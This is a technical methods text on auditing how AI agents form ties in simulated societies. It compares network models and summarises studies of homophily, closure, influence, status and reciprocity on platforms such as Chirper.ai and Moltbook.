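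Researchers have long disputed whether the stochastic actor-oriented model (SAOM) is realistic. Leifeld and Cranmer simulated some networks under the SAOM's assumptions and others under those of the temporal exponential random graph model (ERGM). Each model made better predictions for data that matched its own assumptions. They also tested both models on real data by predicting a wave they had held back. In 2022, Block and several co-authors pointed out that three of the 13 terms in the temporal ERGM used information from that wave. Leifeld and Cranmer accepted that the error invalidated the real-data comparison.

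They still disagree about how to compare the SAOM with the temporal ERGM. Block and his co-authors argue that the models shouldn't be judged by how well they predict individual ties, because their purpose is to explain processes such as reciprocity. Leifeld and Cranmer reply that the SAOM's sequence of small steps is itself a theory, and that the analyst can't switch it off to test it. After they corrected their error, the temporal ERGM became degenerate with the same terms that had worked in the SAOM. They suspect that the SAOM's built-in process can make up for a poor choice of terms.

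As Leifeld and Cranmer point out, good convergence doesn't confirm that the network changed in the steps the model assumes. Researchers who study human networks usually have no record of the real steps, but an auditor can log them in a simulated society of agents. The auditor can then count how often agents changed several ties at once and how often they exchanged messages first. The auditor can also fit a SAOM to the waves and a conditional logit to the choices in between, and check whether the two models lead to the same conclusions.

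### Choosing a model

Amati and colleagues restrict SAOMs to ties that tend to endure, such as friendship or cooperation, which excludes brief events such as phone calls and emails. In *Introduction to Relational Event Modelling*, Boschi and Wit (2026) recommend relational event models for events. These models estimate how the rate of events between a sender and a receiver depends on all earlier events. Earlier exchanges can enter the model as features, so memory causes fewer problems than in a SAOM. To fit the model, the analyst matches each event with a randomly drawn pair that could have interacted at that moment but didn't, and compares their features. This resembles a conditional logit with sampled candidates, except that the analyst has to assume who could have interacted.

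The auditor should use the first row that applies in the following table, because each later row replaces more of the missing records with assumptions.

| What the auditor has | Model to use |
|---|---|
| A log of choices that includes the candidates shown | Conditional logit |
| Events in a known order, without the choice sets | Relational event model |
| Several waves of lasting ties that agents mostly change one at a time | SAOM |
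| Several waves, but with many coordinated changes or too many agents for a SAOM | STERGM |
| A single snapshot | ERGM |

The relational event model also suits lasting ties if the auditor knows the order in which they began and ended. Boschi and Wit note that the model can treat the start and end of a tie as two types of event.

By this rule, a conditional logit suits a simulated marketplace that logs its search results, and a relational event model suits replies on Moltbook if their order is known. A SAOM would suit a few hundred agents whose operator saved only a weekly list of who was working with whom. The weekly follow networks from Chirper.ai are too large for a SAOM, so the STERGM is the remaining option.

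## Separating homophily from shared contacts, task fit and influence

The conditional logit, the ERGM and the SAOM can all include a term for similarity between chooser and candidate. A positive weight on this term is evidence of a preference for similar partners only if the model also accounts for other reasons why linked agents are similar. They may share contacts, suit the same kind of work, or have become more alike after they linked.

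| Rival explanation | What to add to the model | When that is enough | Experiment that settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared contacts | The number of contacts that chooser and candidate share | The data include every trait that agents match on | Randomise which shared contacts the prompt shows |
| Task fit | The candidate's type, with a separate weight for each kind of task | Agents of every type hire for the same tasks | Assign tasks at random, and include choosers without a type |
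| Influence | Similarity before the tie formed, or a SAOM that also models changes in traits | The data include everything that affects both ties and traits | Fix the traits and let agents choose their ties |

### How closure amplifies a preference

Suppose two model families are equally large, and agents are 1.8 times as likely to pick a candidate from their own family as an otherwise identical candidate from the other. If they choose from everyone, 64% of their ties stay within the family. If they then gradually replace these ties but can pick only contacts of their contacts, the pool of candidates changes. A contact's contact belongs to the agent's own family if both ties connecting them stay within a family or both cross between families, which at first happens in 0.64² + 0.36², or 54%, of cases. The preference raises the within-family share of the new ties to 68%. As new ties replace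 old ones, the pool includes more candidates from the agent's own family, and the share rises until it settles at 75%. With a preference of 2 or more, the families would eventually separate completely.

*Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks* calls the preference for similar partners "choice homophily" and the homophily that comes from limited opportunities "induced homophily". Each reinforces the other, so an analyst can't separate them without considering how the network grew.

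Closure doesn't always increase sorting. If the agents in the example lost their preference, only 54% of their new ties would stay within the family, and the sorting would fade. *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation* (2022) proves that closing triangles makes a network with homophily more integrated. But if ties within groups are more likely than ties between them, closing triangles integrates the network less than adding ties in general does. The ring-shaped families described earlier stayed separate under closure only because no tie connected them at the start.

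With a full log, a conditional logit that includes shared contacts corrects for closure in either case. In the example, its same-family weight is 0.59, the logarithm of 1.8, whether the within-family share is 64% or 75%.

### Hidden traits that look like closure

A model that leaves out closure can overstate homophily. It can also overstate closure if it leaves out a trait that agents match on. Suppose agents prefer partners who write tersely, and the auditor didn't measure writing style. If A and B both work with C, all three probably write tersely. A and B are then likely to choose each other even if neither cares that they both know C.

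Dano, Graham and Sbai Sassi (2026), in *Homophily and transitivity in dynamic network formation*, asked whether data on ties alone can tell these two explanations apart. In their model, agents *i* and *j* have a tie in period *t* if

α × (1 if they had a tie in the last period) + β × (contacts they shared in the last period) + *A*ᵢⱼ

is at least as large as a random term. The value *A*ᵢⱼ belongs to the pair and never changes. It covers every hidden reason why the two suit each other, and the model places no restrictions on it. With a single snapshot, the question has no answer, because a suitable set of pair values can produce any network at all.

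Four successive networks can be enough to separate the effect of shared contacts from the pair value. Take a pair that has no tie in the first and last networks and has one in exactly one of the two in between. The pair value is the same in both periods, so it can't explain which of them has the tie. Suppose the pair shared no contacts in the first network and two in the second and third. A tie in the second network then follows a period with no shared contacts, and a tie in the third follows a period with two. If shared contacts don't affect agents' choices, the tie is equally likely to be in either network. If β, the effect of each shared contact, is 0.5, the tie is exp(0.5 × 2), or about 2.7, times as likely to be in the third network as in the second.

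The comparison works only if the ties around the pair stayed the same between the second and third networks, which becomes a serious restriction in large societies. In one of Dano and colleagues' examples, the first network is random and the pair values lie within fixed limits. The chance of finding usable cases then falls to zero as the number of agents grows, so adding agents doesn't make the estimate reliable. In another example, where very dissimilar agents never link, the estimate converges on the true value. The method therefore seems best suited to platforms where agents work in fairly separate groups. It also assumes that ties are mutual and that hidden traits don't change. Agents whose memories alter how they write or work would violate the second assumption.

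What an operator should do depends partly on why the agents cluster. Dano and colleagues point out that a temporary intervention can permanently change a network if agents value shared contacts, but generally not if the clustering comes from fixed traits. A week of mixed projects might therefore be enough in the first case but have no lasting effect in the second.

In a simulation, the auditor can randomise which shared contacts the prompt lists. The listed contacts are then independent of the agents' hidden traits, so any effect on choices comes from the contacts themselves. As with any extra questions, the auditor should run this test on saved copies of the agents.

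### Hiring for the task

A coding agent may hire other coding agents because it has coding work to delegate, rather than because it prefers agents like itself. *Not Birds of a Feather* (Wang, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) separated task fit from homophily by first measuring whom agents without a personality would hire.

The chooser received a task and six candidate profiles. Five were each high on one of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the sixth was balanced. Each of the five had a strength and a drawback. The conscientious candidate, for example, reliably finished its work but could be slow to abandon a plan. According to the prompt, all six had the same model, tools, knowledge, speed and cost. The software shuffled their names and order for each trial. Every chooser ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

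The first study had 150 trials with neutral choosers, covering 15 tasks in five categories. In the second study, each chooser had one of the five marked personalities, with 45 trials per personality (225 in total), and could always pick a candidate of its own type.

| Type | Share of neutral choosers' picks | How often choosers of this type picked their own type |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 68.7% | 28.9% |
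| Open | 22.0% | 24.4% |
| Neurotic | 9.3% | 2.2% |
| Extraverted | 0% | 0% |
| Agreeable | 0% | 0% |
| Balanced | 0% | No such choosers |

Neutral choosers matched personalities to tasks. They picked the open candidate for every creative task, and the conscientious one in 97% of planning trials, 97% of problem-solving trials and 90% of information-synthesis trials. For analytical tasks, they picked the conscientious candidate 60% of the time and the neurotic one 37% of the time, usually because the neurotic candidate's profile described it as vigilant.

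Choosers with a personality picked their own type in 25 of 225 trials (11.1%), significantly less than the 16.7% expected from random choice (*p* = 0.025). If all five types had chosen exactly as the study's neutral choosers did, they would have picked their own type in 45 trials (20%). This contradicts Wang and colleagues' suggestion that the low figure could arise mechanically because the tasks favoured types that most choosers didn't have. Conscientious choosers account for 18 of the 20 missing picks, since they chose their own type 13 times instead of about 31. They hired neurotic and open candidates instead, typically explaining that these would supply what they lacked. Extraverted and agreeable choosers never picked their own type, but this isn't evidence about similarity because neutral choosers never picked those types either.

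The baseline also shows that task fit can easily be mistaken for homophily. Suppose 60% of a society's agents are conscientious, 10% belong to each of the other four marked types, and all of them choose as the neutral choosers did. They would pick their own type 44% of the time. The estimate from a conditional logit with only a same-type term would be that agents are four times as likely to pick their own type as any other given candidate, even though similarity doesn't affect their choices. Giving each candidate type a separate weight in each task category would remove this false effect.

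Correcting for task fit requires agents of different types to choose partners for the same tasks. If only conscientious agents hire for planning work, we can't tell from the data whether they want a planner or someone like themselves. Assigning tasks to agents at random solves this problem.

The study used one small model, and newer or larger ones may choose differently. The exact wording of the short profiles may also matter as much as the traits they describe. A separate model that rated the candidates' writing scored the neurotic agent as highly conscientious too, so that agent's success in analytical tasks may not be due to neuroticism. The preference for complementary partners needs its own test. An auditor could tell a random half of the choosers that the partner will do the whole job alone. If conscientious choosers then return to conscientious candidates, they had been choosing complementary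 partners to supply what they lacked themselves.

Results may differ for ties unrelated to work. Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks but Overestimate Political Homophily*, had language models generate social networks for invented people. The networks matched real ones in density, clustering and the distribution of ties, but the models gave more weight to political similarity than to any other kind and significantly overestimated its role. These networks show how a model predicts people will form ties, so they are weak evidence of whom an agent would hire.

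### Whether models favour their own kind

If one model writes better proposals than the others, every agent may prefer to hire it, including agents that run on the same model. An auditor who looked only at the agents running on that model would mistake this preference for homophily.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, had models choose between two offers of the same product, one with a human-written description and one with a description by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Seven of the eight models tested picked the offer with GPT-4's text 79% to 96% of the time. Human research assistants preferred that offer 28% of the time. For abstracts of scientific papers, the research assistants preferred GPT-4's version in 60% of comparisons, so part of the models' preference there may reflect better writing.

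A model can favour model-written text in general without favouring its own. In a later version of the experiment, the same five models both wrote the texts and chose between them. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed those results, removing the effects of how attractive each writer's text was to all choosers and how much each chooser favoured model-written text in general. The remaining preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The experiment had a 97% chance of detecting a preference of five points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has an interest in the result, but the data are public. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

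In the re-analysis, list order decided 72% of the comparisons that involved Llama 3.1 70B's own product descriptions, compared with 26% of the other comparisons. The raw figures suggested a bias of almost 20 points against its own descriptions, but among comparisons that came out the same way in both orders, the gap was two points in their favour.

The own-model premium would look highly significant if each of the 21,828 trials counted as independent. But results varied between pairs of models about four times as much as that assumption allows. Adding models therefore improves an audit of own-model preference more than adding trials does. With five models, increasing the number of trials per pair from 200 to 3,000 raises the chance of detecting a five-point premium from 66% to 85%. With ten models and 200 trials per pair, the chance is 92%.

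Żatuchin also reviews studies in which models score other models' answers. In some of them, the judges favoured their own model family by roughly 3 to 12 points. Agents may therefore still have a small family preference, especially when they evaluate work rather than sales texts.

Visible names have a much clearer effect. Del Giudice and colleagues gave agents false family labels in some of their cooperative games, and the agents' groups followed the labels far more closely than the actual models. Colour names such as "teal" and "coral" also split the agents, and without labels the grouping disappeared. However, these groups are based on how often an agent's next vote matched that of a peer who had messaged it, so they reflect whom agents listened to as well as whom they contacted.

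### Growing alike after linking

Agents may grow similar to the accounts they follow, whose posts enter their prompts and perhaps their memories. They may also yield more readily to peers of their own kind. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models went along with a majority 13.3% of the time when they knew nothing about its identity, and 17.4% of the time when it consisted of other AIs. The rate was 16.4% when the majority came from their own model family, but that increase was not statistically significant.

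*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) showed that researchers generally can't separate influence from homophily using records of ties and behaviour without strong assumptions. Suppose two agents link because both are interested in football, and the data don't record that interest. When a tournament starts, one posts about it, and the other does so a day later. In a regression, the first agent's posts would predict the second's, even though neither agent influenced the other.

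Shalizi and Thomas show that asymmetries between coefficients can't identify a causal effect, so an analyst can't infer influence just because followed accounts predict their followers better than the reverse. They also show that simple imitation can produce a strong correlation between a permanent trait and a behaviour that has no natural connection to it. If a few family A agents happen to take up a topic and their contacts copy them, the topic may come to look like a trait of family A.

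*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) explains that shared surroundings also make it harder to tell why connected people are alike, because they are often exposed to the same outside events. On a platform for agents, a list of trending posts or an update to the underlying model can change many connected agents at once.

Even a SAOM that covers both ties and traits has no way of correcting for the unrecorded interest in football.

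### What the Chirper.ai data show

In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy tried to rule out influence by looking at similarity when ties formed. According to the appendix, for each month they divided the average similarity between an agent's posts and those of the accounts it followed by the agent's average similarity to accounts it had no tie to. This ratio averaged 1.91 over the year. They report that agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow similar accounts, but the ratio compares similarity scores, not chances of following.

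The ratio also may not reflect how similar accounts were when one followed the other. Hashemi and Macy represent each agent by the average of its posts, and the formula doesn't restrict these to posts written before the tie. If accounts became more alike after linking, that would also raise the ratio.

Hashemi and Macy found that similarity between connected accounts rose about sixfold over a year. The same happened among 4,805 agents that had started without a backstory, the text that normally gives an agent its personality. Influence would produce this pattern, but they don't report whether unconnected accounts converged over the same period, so part of the increase may be a change across the whole platform.

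Fadaei and colleagues measured influence on gendered language more directly. They regressed the weekly change in an agent's score on its previous score and the average previous score of the accounts it followed. The regression controls for each agent's constant traits and any change common to all agents in a given week. The table shows how far an agent's score moved, in standard deviations, when the average of the accounts it followed was one standard deviation higher. An asterisk marks estimates with *p* below 0.01.

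| Weeks | Ordinary regression | With instrumental variables |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.03* | −0.07 |
| 9–16 | −0.02* | −0.79 |
| 17–24 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 25–32 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 33–40 | 0.02* | 0.07* |
| 41–48 | 0.05* | 0.25* |
| 49–52 | 0.01 | 0.44 |

The second column is an attempt to isolate cause and effect. It uses accounts two steps away, which an agent doesn't follow but which the accounts it follows do. The regression uses only the part of the followed accounts' scores that the distant accounts' scores predict. This isolates influence only if the distant accounts affect the agent solely through the accounts it follows. On Chirper.ai, agents could also find posts through searches and trending topics, so some influence may have bypassed the followed accounts. Interests that change over time are another problem, because an agent may share them with the distant accounts too.

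Both methods find significant influence only in weeks 33 to 48. New follows had favoured similar accounts in the first eight weeks, so Fadaei and colleagues conclude that selection came first and influence later. This order is plausible, and studies of people have also found it, but the estimates depend on assumptions that the platform probably violated.

### Fixing the traits or the ties

To rule out influence as the reason tied agents share a trait more often than expected, an experimenter can use traits that a tie can't change, such as an agent's model family or an assigned label. If the trait is assigned at random, it is also unrelated to hidden interests or abilities, apart from chance differences.

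The analysis has to measure similarity by the assigned trait, not by the behaviour that trait was meant to produce. On Chirper.ai, agents' posts moved away from their backstories over time. An auditor who assigned personas but measured similarity from recent posts would again mix influence with homophily.

To measure influence, the auditor can assign ties at random, prevent agents from changing them, and check whether agents become more like their assigned contacts. Agents with random ties have not selected each other, and their surroundings are no more alike than those of other pairs.

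Agents can still learn a preference from what they observe when labels are fixed. Chen had groups of agents with arbitrary labels share points for ten rounds, then tested whom each agent favoured when giving points away was costly. On 11 of 15 OpenAI models, this history widened the gap between what agents gave their own group and what they gave the other group by about 3.5 to 8 points out of 10. Agents also favoured strangers with their group's label. Chen then replaced the real histories with scripted ones. Favouritism almost vanished when the script showed both groups being treated equally, and on all 15 models it reversed when the agent's own group appeared to favour the other group.

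GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no favouritism after real rounds of play, but Astra responded strongly to a scripted history of polarised groups. A preference that is absent at the start of a run can therefore appear later, even in a recent model. An auditor can detect this by giving the same choice sets to copies of the agents saved at the start and at several later points.

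## Separating popularity, status and reciprocity

Popularity and status are the hardest of the five tendencies to tell apart. High-ranking agents attract more ties over time. Ties can also raise an agent's rank, for example when a marketplace calculates reputation scores from the number of past clients. By the time an auditor sees the network, the highest-ranking agents may largely be the ones with the most ties.

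### How a status effect imitates popularity

Suppose a marketplace has 10 lead planners and 90 ordinary agents, and each of them makes 100 hires. No agent can see how often others have hired a candidate, but each is three times as likely to pick any given lead as any given ordinary agent. The leads then receive about 250 hires each and the ordinary agents about 83.

An auditor fits a conditional logit to later choices and includes only the logarithm of each candidate's past hires. Leads have three times as many past hires and are three times as likely to get the next one, so the popularity weight comes out just below 1. Preferential attachment would produce almost exactly the same weight, although no agent has seen a count of past hires. The weight would also be close to 1 if choosers favoured leads by a factor of two or five.

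An auditor can also mistake popularity for status. If an operator launches the lead agents with links to everyone, and other agents choose partners who already have many links, a model that includes only rank will show a status effect. Choices from the start of a run are the most useful for telling the two apart, because rank has not yet had time to affect the link counts.

### Terms for rank

| Term | Feature | What a positive weight means |
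|---|---|---|
| Chooser's rank | *r*ᵢ | High-ranking agents make more ties |
| Candidate's rank | *r*ⱼ | Agents prefer high-ranking candidates |
| Difference in rank | (*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)² | Agents prefer candidates of a different rank (a negative weight means homophily) |
| Candidate's incoming ties | log *d*ⱼ | Agents prefer candidates that already have many ties |

Snijders and Lomi (2019) argue in *Beyond homophily* that a model with a numerical attribute should combine terms like the first three instead of relying on similarity alone. The difference between the ranks has to be squared or taken as an absolute value, because the plain difference is one rank minus the other and adds nothing to a model that already contains both. The chooser's rank cancels out of a conditional logit because it is the same for every candidate, but ERGMs and SAOMs need it because they also model how many ties each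 agent makes.

Homophily and a status effect can occur together. For example, with weights of 0.6 on the candidate's rank and −0.3 on the squared difference between the candidate's and chooser's ranks, agents prefer candidates one rank above themselves.

### How a preference for high rank becomes apparent heterophily

If a model leaves out the candidate's rank, the same-rank term can pick up the effect of that rank. Suppose every list contains one manager and one worker, and all choosers pick the manager 80% of the time, whatever their own rank. The auditor fits a model with only a same-rank term.

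| Workers' share of choosers | Picks of the chooser's own rank | Estimated same-rank weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | −1.39 |
| 80% | 32% | −0.75 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 |

The same preference for managers looks like heterophily when most choosers are workers and like homophily when most are managers. Adding the candidate's rank corrects this in the last three rows, where the weight on being a manager is 1.39 and the same-rank weight is zero. It can't help in the first row, where all choosers are workers. Every worker then shares the chooser's rank and no manager does, so the two features contain the same information.

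With two ranks and lists of this kind, the auditor can calculate the weights by hand. The auditor first finds the log-odds that a manager picks a manager and the log-odds that a worker picks a manager. The weight on the candidate's rank is the average of the two. To get the same-rank weight, the auditor subtracts the workers' log-odds from the managers' and halves the result.

### Managers in the company network

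The homophily weight of −2.44 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Papachristou and Yuan's company network may be an example of this problem. They call the result heterophily and report that agents playing employees often chose managers, which they attribute to the better career prospects such contacts offer. But their regression has no term for the candidate's rank, so it is only a hypothesis that the agents were seeking out managers.

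If agents playing managers also preferred managers, the negative weight would reflect a status effect, but if they preferred subordinates, it would reflect real heterophily.

The homophily weight also varies a lot with the candidate lists. When a recommender chose the candidates, Claude's homophily weight shrank to −0.87, while its popularity weight rose from 0.71 to 1.85. If managers in this company have more contacts than others, the popularity term may account for part of their appeal. GPT-4.1 Mini's homophily weight was −0.84 with lists of 50 candidates and −0.23, no longer significant, with lists of 100.

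The experiment with invented candidates rules out popularity as the explanation, but it can't separate a preference for managers from a preference for people in a different role, because every chooser was given the role of an ordinary employee, as in the first row of the table above.

The coding of the similarity variable is also a problem. The supplement describes it as 0 for a co-worker and 1 for a manager in this experiment. If the regression used those values unchanged, the variable's negative weight would mean that choosers avoided managers. The analysis may have reversed the coding, and the public code should show whether it did.

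### Attributes that attract ties

An attribute that isn't formally a rank can act like one. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found this in a dataset of more than a million decisions by four models. In the runs with attributes, each network grew to 350 agents, and each newcomer picked three members from a list of 50. The researchers varied the model and the attribute across these runs but didn't manipulate the tie counts. Every list showed the members' actual counts, which depended on earlier choices.

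For several attributes, ties between groups ran mainly in one direction. Agents with male profiles chose female ones more often than the reverse, agents without a degree chose graduates, and non-practising agents chose religiously practising ones.

The gender figures are detailed enough to roughly separate the weight on the candidate being a woman from the weight on the candidate sharing the chooser's gender. On average across the models, about 45% of all ties went from women to women and 25% from men to men. If each gender made half of the ties, as the study's baseline implies, another 25% went from men to women and 5% from women to men. Women therefore picked women 90% of the time, while men picked both genders equally often. The log-odds of picking a woman are 2.2 for women and 0 for men, which makes both weights 1.1, and men seem indifferent because the two weights cancel out for them.

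Part of the apparent preference for women may be a popularity effect. In the runs where Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared final tie counts, women had 7.4 ties on average and men 4.5. Each newcomer made three of its ties itself, so women received about 4.4 and men about 1.5. The lists showed tie totals, so an agent that chose only well-connected contacts would also have picked more women. A conditional logit on the original lists could partly separate the effects of gender and popularity, because some women had few ties and some men had many.

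In a separate baseline where the lists showed tie counts but no attributes, all four models almost always picked the members with the most ties. This shows that they respond to counts, but not how strongly they do so when the lists include other information.

The averages may not describe any one model. For gender, assortativity was 0.85 with GPT-4o Mini and 0.24 with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

### Roles and model strength

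Zhang and Krishnamurthy varied role and model strength separately in their testbed of 100 agents. They measured an agent's influence as its outgoing communication divided by its incoming communication. Since recipients decide how much communication to accept, the ratio compares how much others accept from an agent with how much it accepts from them.

| What differed | Agents compared | Which agents usually became more influential |
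|---|---|---|
| Model only | A stronger and a weaker model from the same family | Those with the stronger model |
| Role only | Explainer and Verifier; Proponent and Opponent; Comprehensive and Selective Analyst | Those with the first role in each pair |
| Both | The same roles, with the stronger model in the second role of each pair | Still those with the first role |

The last comparison is good evidence that a role can outweigh model strength, but it doesn't show that recipients respond to the role's name. Each recipient sees the sender's role, model name and pitch, and the prompt asks the recipient to consider how persuasive and confident the pitch is. Explainers may write better pitches than Verifiers. An auditor could test this by swapping the role labels on some of the Explainers' and Verifiers' pitches.

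The prompts don't show tie counts, so recipients can't directly favour a sender for its popularity. Popularity instead affects which agents the software brings together, because the software favours prominent types, though it picks at random within a type. If half of the agents are Explainers and they account for 70% of outgoing communication, the software will make an Explainer the next sender almost 70% of the time, but each Explainer is equally likely to be picked, however popular it is.

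As a remedy, Zhang and Krishnamurthy tested a penalty that weakened ties from Explainers to Verifiers. It modestly improved the network's answers where the less capable agents had become central. But the penalty depends on the agents' roles, not their number of ties, so the improvement doesn't show that popularity caused the problem.

### Randomising rank and tie count separately

To measure the effects of status and popularity separately, the auditor can randomize each candidate's displayed rank and tie count independently of each other in every list. In real networks, an agent rarely has to choose between a lead planner with two clients and an ordinary agent with 40. Randomizing makes such choices common, and they are the most informative because a status effect favours the lead planner while a popularity effect favours the ordinary agent.

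The chooser's rank should also vary at random, which it did not in the company experiment. With half of the choosers and half of the candidates at each of two ranks, 1,000 choices from lists of ten give a standard error of about 0.07 for both the candidate-rank weight and the same-rank weight. That is small enough to detect a weight of 0.2, which makes a candidate 1.22 times as likely to get the tie.

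The displayed counts should cover the range that agents will see in use. They should include several values, such as 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, so the auditor can check whether each tripling has about the same effect, as it would if the effect follows the logarithm of the count. The effect of a count may also differ by rank. For example, having only one client may make a lead planner look suspicious but an ordinary agent look new. An interaction term, the product of rank and log count, allows for this.

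An agent choosing a partner may treat rank and tie counts as signs of quality. It may assume that a "lead" is competent, or that an agent with 40 clients does good work. These still count as status and popularity effects under the definitions used here, but an operator may want to know whether they persist when better information is available. To test this, the auditor can add a test score, also drawn at random, to every profile and see how much the weights on rank and tie count shrink.

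Invented counts work for single choices but not for a whole society, because a candidate's displayed count no longer depends on earlier choices. That removes the feedback that lets an early lead grow. Agents with memory may also notice that the numbers keep changing. For a society, the auditor can assign ranks at random at the start, keep them fixed, and compare three kinds of run:

| Tie counts in the lists | What the runs show |
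|---|---|
| Hidden | How many extra ties high-ranking agents receive because of their rank alone |
| Real, but shuffled among the candidates on each list | How agents choose when they see counts that say nothing about the candidates |
| Real and attached to the right candidates | How much popularity adds to inequality and to the advantage of high rank |

If ties are more concentrated in the third kind of run than in the second, agents are following the counts. If high-ranking agents also have a larger advantage in the third kind than in the runs with hidden counts, popularity is probably amplifying the effect of status. Each agent should appear on the same number of lists in all three kinds of run, because unequal exposure could produce the same differences.

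### Returning a tie or being active

Reciprocity has a similar problem, because active agents form many mutual ties by chance. Suppose a forum has 20 busy agents and 80 quiet ones. Busy agents reply to more agents, and they receive more replies because they post more. The chance that one agent replies to another is 50% if both are busy, 12.5% if only one is, and 2% if neither is. These chances are the same whether or not the other agent has already replied.

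About 21% of the ties in this forum are mutual, although only 7% of all possible ties exist. An ERGM with terms only for edges and mutual pairs would give reciprocity a coefficient of about 1.4, as if an existing tie multiplied the odds of a return tie by 3.9. Adding terms for busy senders and busy receivers would reduce the coefficient to zero. In a real network, agents' activity varies more gradually, so the model needs each agent's posting and replying rates, preferably from an earlier period.

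With a log, the auditor knows which tie came first and which candidates each agent saw. The candidates matter because many platforms notify an account when another account follows or answers it, which makes the other account more likely to be in the notified account's next choice set. An agent that follows accounts at random from its notifications will appear to reciprocate if the auditor assumes that it could have followed anyone.

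The cleanest test of reciprocity is to give saved copies of the agents the same lists of candidates and mark a random half of the candidates as having already hired the chooser. Marked and unmarked candidates then have the same activity, quality and exposure on average, so any difference in how often choosers pick them is due to the existing tie.

### When agents accept every proposal

When ties require consent, a network can have perfect reciprocity even if no agent looked for a partner that had already chosen it. Papachristou and Yuan ran a version of their homophily simulation in which the chosen agent had to confirm the link. The chosen agent agreed every time, across the several models and temperatures they tried. They treat this as a sign that their results are robust, which is reasonable for the question of who proposes to whom.

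An audit of reciprocity can't model acceptance if agents never refuse a proposal. Without refusals to compare with the acceptances, the model can't estimate whether agents are more likely to accept similar, popular or high-ranking proposers. The auditor can only put an upper limit on the refusal rate. For example, if 250 independent proposals produced no refusals, the rate is probably below 1.2%.

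Agents may accept every proposal because they give up nothing by accepting. If each agent could have only five ties and had to drop a partner to accept a sixth, some would probably refuse. The auditor can also send some proposals from randomly chosen agents, which keeps the proposers' own preferences out of the comparison. Even then, accepting a proposal differs from returning a tie unprompted, because an agent that receives a proposal responds to one given candidate, whereas an agent that returns a tie picks that candidate from a list.

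### Reciprocity on Moltbook

Published figures for Moltbook show how much measured reciprocity depends on definitions. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) analysed the forum's first three and a half days, counting a tie when one agent replied at least once to another's post or comment. Of 70,145 ties among 5,981 agents, 19.7% were mutual. Holtz contrasts this with rates of 30% to 70% in some human online networks.

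Counting pairs instead of ties gives a lower figure for the same data. The ties connect 63,246 pairs of agents, and in about 6,900 of those pairs (10.9%) the agents replied to each other. Both figures are correct, but an auditor who compared one platform's share of ties with another's share of pairs would find a difference even if the platforms were equally reciprocal.

Reciprocity also depends on the kind of tie. Following back takes one action, and the link then stays in place. To return a reply, an agent has to see something the other agent wrote that is worth answering. Only 6.5% of comments on Moltbook received any reply. Comparing agents' replies with human networks of follows or friendships therefore gives little evidence of whether agents are less inclined to reciprocate. A better comparison would use replies among people on a similar forum over a similarly short period. The length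 of the period matters because half of the comments Holtz collected date from 30 January, the day before the data end, which left little time for answers.

Differences in activity also limit reciprocity. The median agent received replies from six others but replied to only one. An agent with those numbers can return at most one of the six ties it receives, however much it favours agents that have replied to it.

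Whether 19.7% is high depends on the baseline. Only 0.2% of all possible ties exist, so mutual ties are about 100 times as common as they would be if agents replied to each other at random. Hou and Ji used the same definition of a tie and data up to 2 February, but they reached the opposite conclusion by comparing the real network with their rewired networks, a stricter baseline. Patterns of three agents with mutual ties were rarer in the real network than in the rewired ones. Activity can account for many mutual ties, as in the example of busy and quiet agents.

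The second result may be an artifact of sampling. Hou and Ji counted these patterns in a random sample of 5,000 of the 17,417 agents and found a shortage of nearly every pattern that contains a tie. Rewiring preserves the number of ties in the full network but not in a sample, where the number depends heavily on how many of the most active agents are included. A sample with too few ties could produce this shortage. Comparing the share of mutual ties in the full network with that in the rewired versions would avoid the problem.

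Human operators can raise or lower measured reciprocity through the instructions they give their agents. Some may tell their agents to answer everyone who comments, which would raise reciprocity even if the model had no such tendency. Others may use agents to advertise, which would lower it, because an account that posts the same advertisement under hundreds of posts creates hundreds of ties that hardly anyone returns. About a third of the messages in the early data were exact duplicates, including promotions for cryptocurrencies. If 20,000 of the ties came from such messages and none of them was mutual, reciprocity among the remaining ties would be 27.5%.

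Holtz could not verify that autonomous agents wrote all of the content on Moltbook, and Hou and Ji describe it as a hybrid of humans and AI. An auditor can at least remove duplicated messages and report the results with and without them. A relational event model can then estimate whether an agent becomes more likely to reply to another after receiving a reply from it, given how active both are. The auditor would have to run the same agents under different instructions to find out how much of that tendency comes from the underlying language model and how much from the operator's instructions.

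## Checking whether the model fits

Software for ERGMs and SAOMs usually reports weights for homophily, reciprocity and closure even when the model fits the network poorly. Before interpreting the weights, an auditor should check whether the fitted model produces networks that look like the real one.

### Comparing simulated networks with the observed one

*Goodness of Fit of Social Network Models* (Hunter, Goodreau and Handcock, 2008) sets out the usual check for ERGMs. The analyst simulates many networks from the fitted model (100 in the paper) and measures several features of each. If a feature's observed value is outside the range that covers 95% of its simulated values, the model doesn't reproduce that feature.

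The features should be ones that the fitting procedure didn't use. As Snijders (2023), in *Model specification*, points out, those it did use match automatically once the estimation has converged. Four kinds of feature are common:

- **Degree distribution:** how many agents have no ties, one tie, two ties and so on, with separate counts for incoming and outgoing ties.
- **Shared partners:** how many ties connect agents with no shared contact, one shared contact and so on.
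- **Distances:** how many steps the shortest path between two agents takes, and how many pairs have no path between them.
- **Triad counts:** how often each of the 16 possible patterns of ties among three agents occurs.

Hunter and colleagues checked the first three in a school with 205 pupils and 203 mutual friendships. A model with terms for sex, grade and race, including homophily, roughly reproduced the distances but badly underestimated clustering. In its simulated networks, two friends usually had no friend in common, while real friends had up to five. Adding terms for shared contacts and for pupils' numbers of friends largely corrected this. Every homophily coefficient also shrank, because leaving out these processes had made homophily look stronger than it was.

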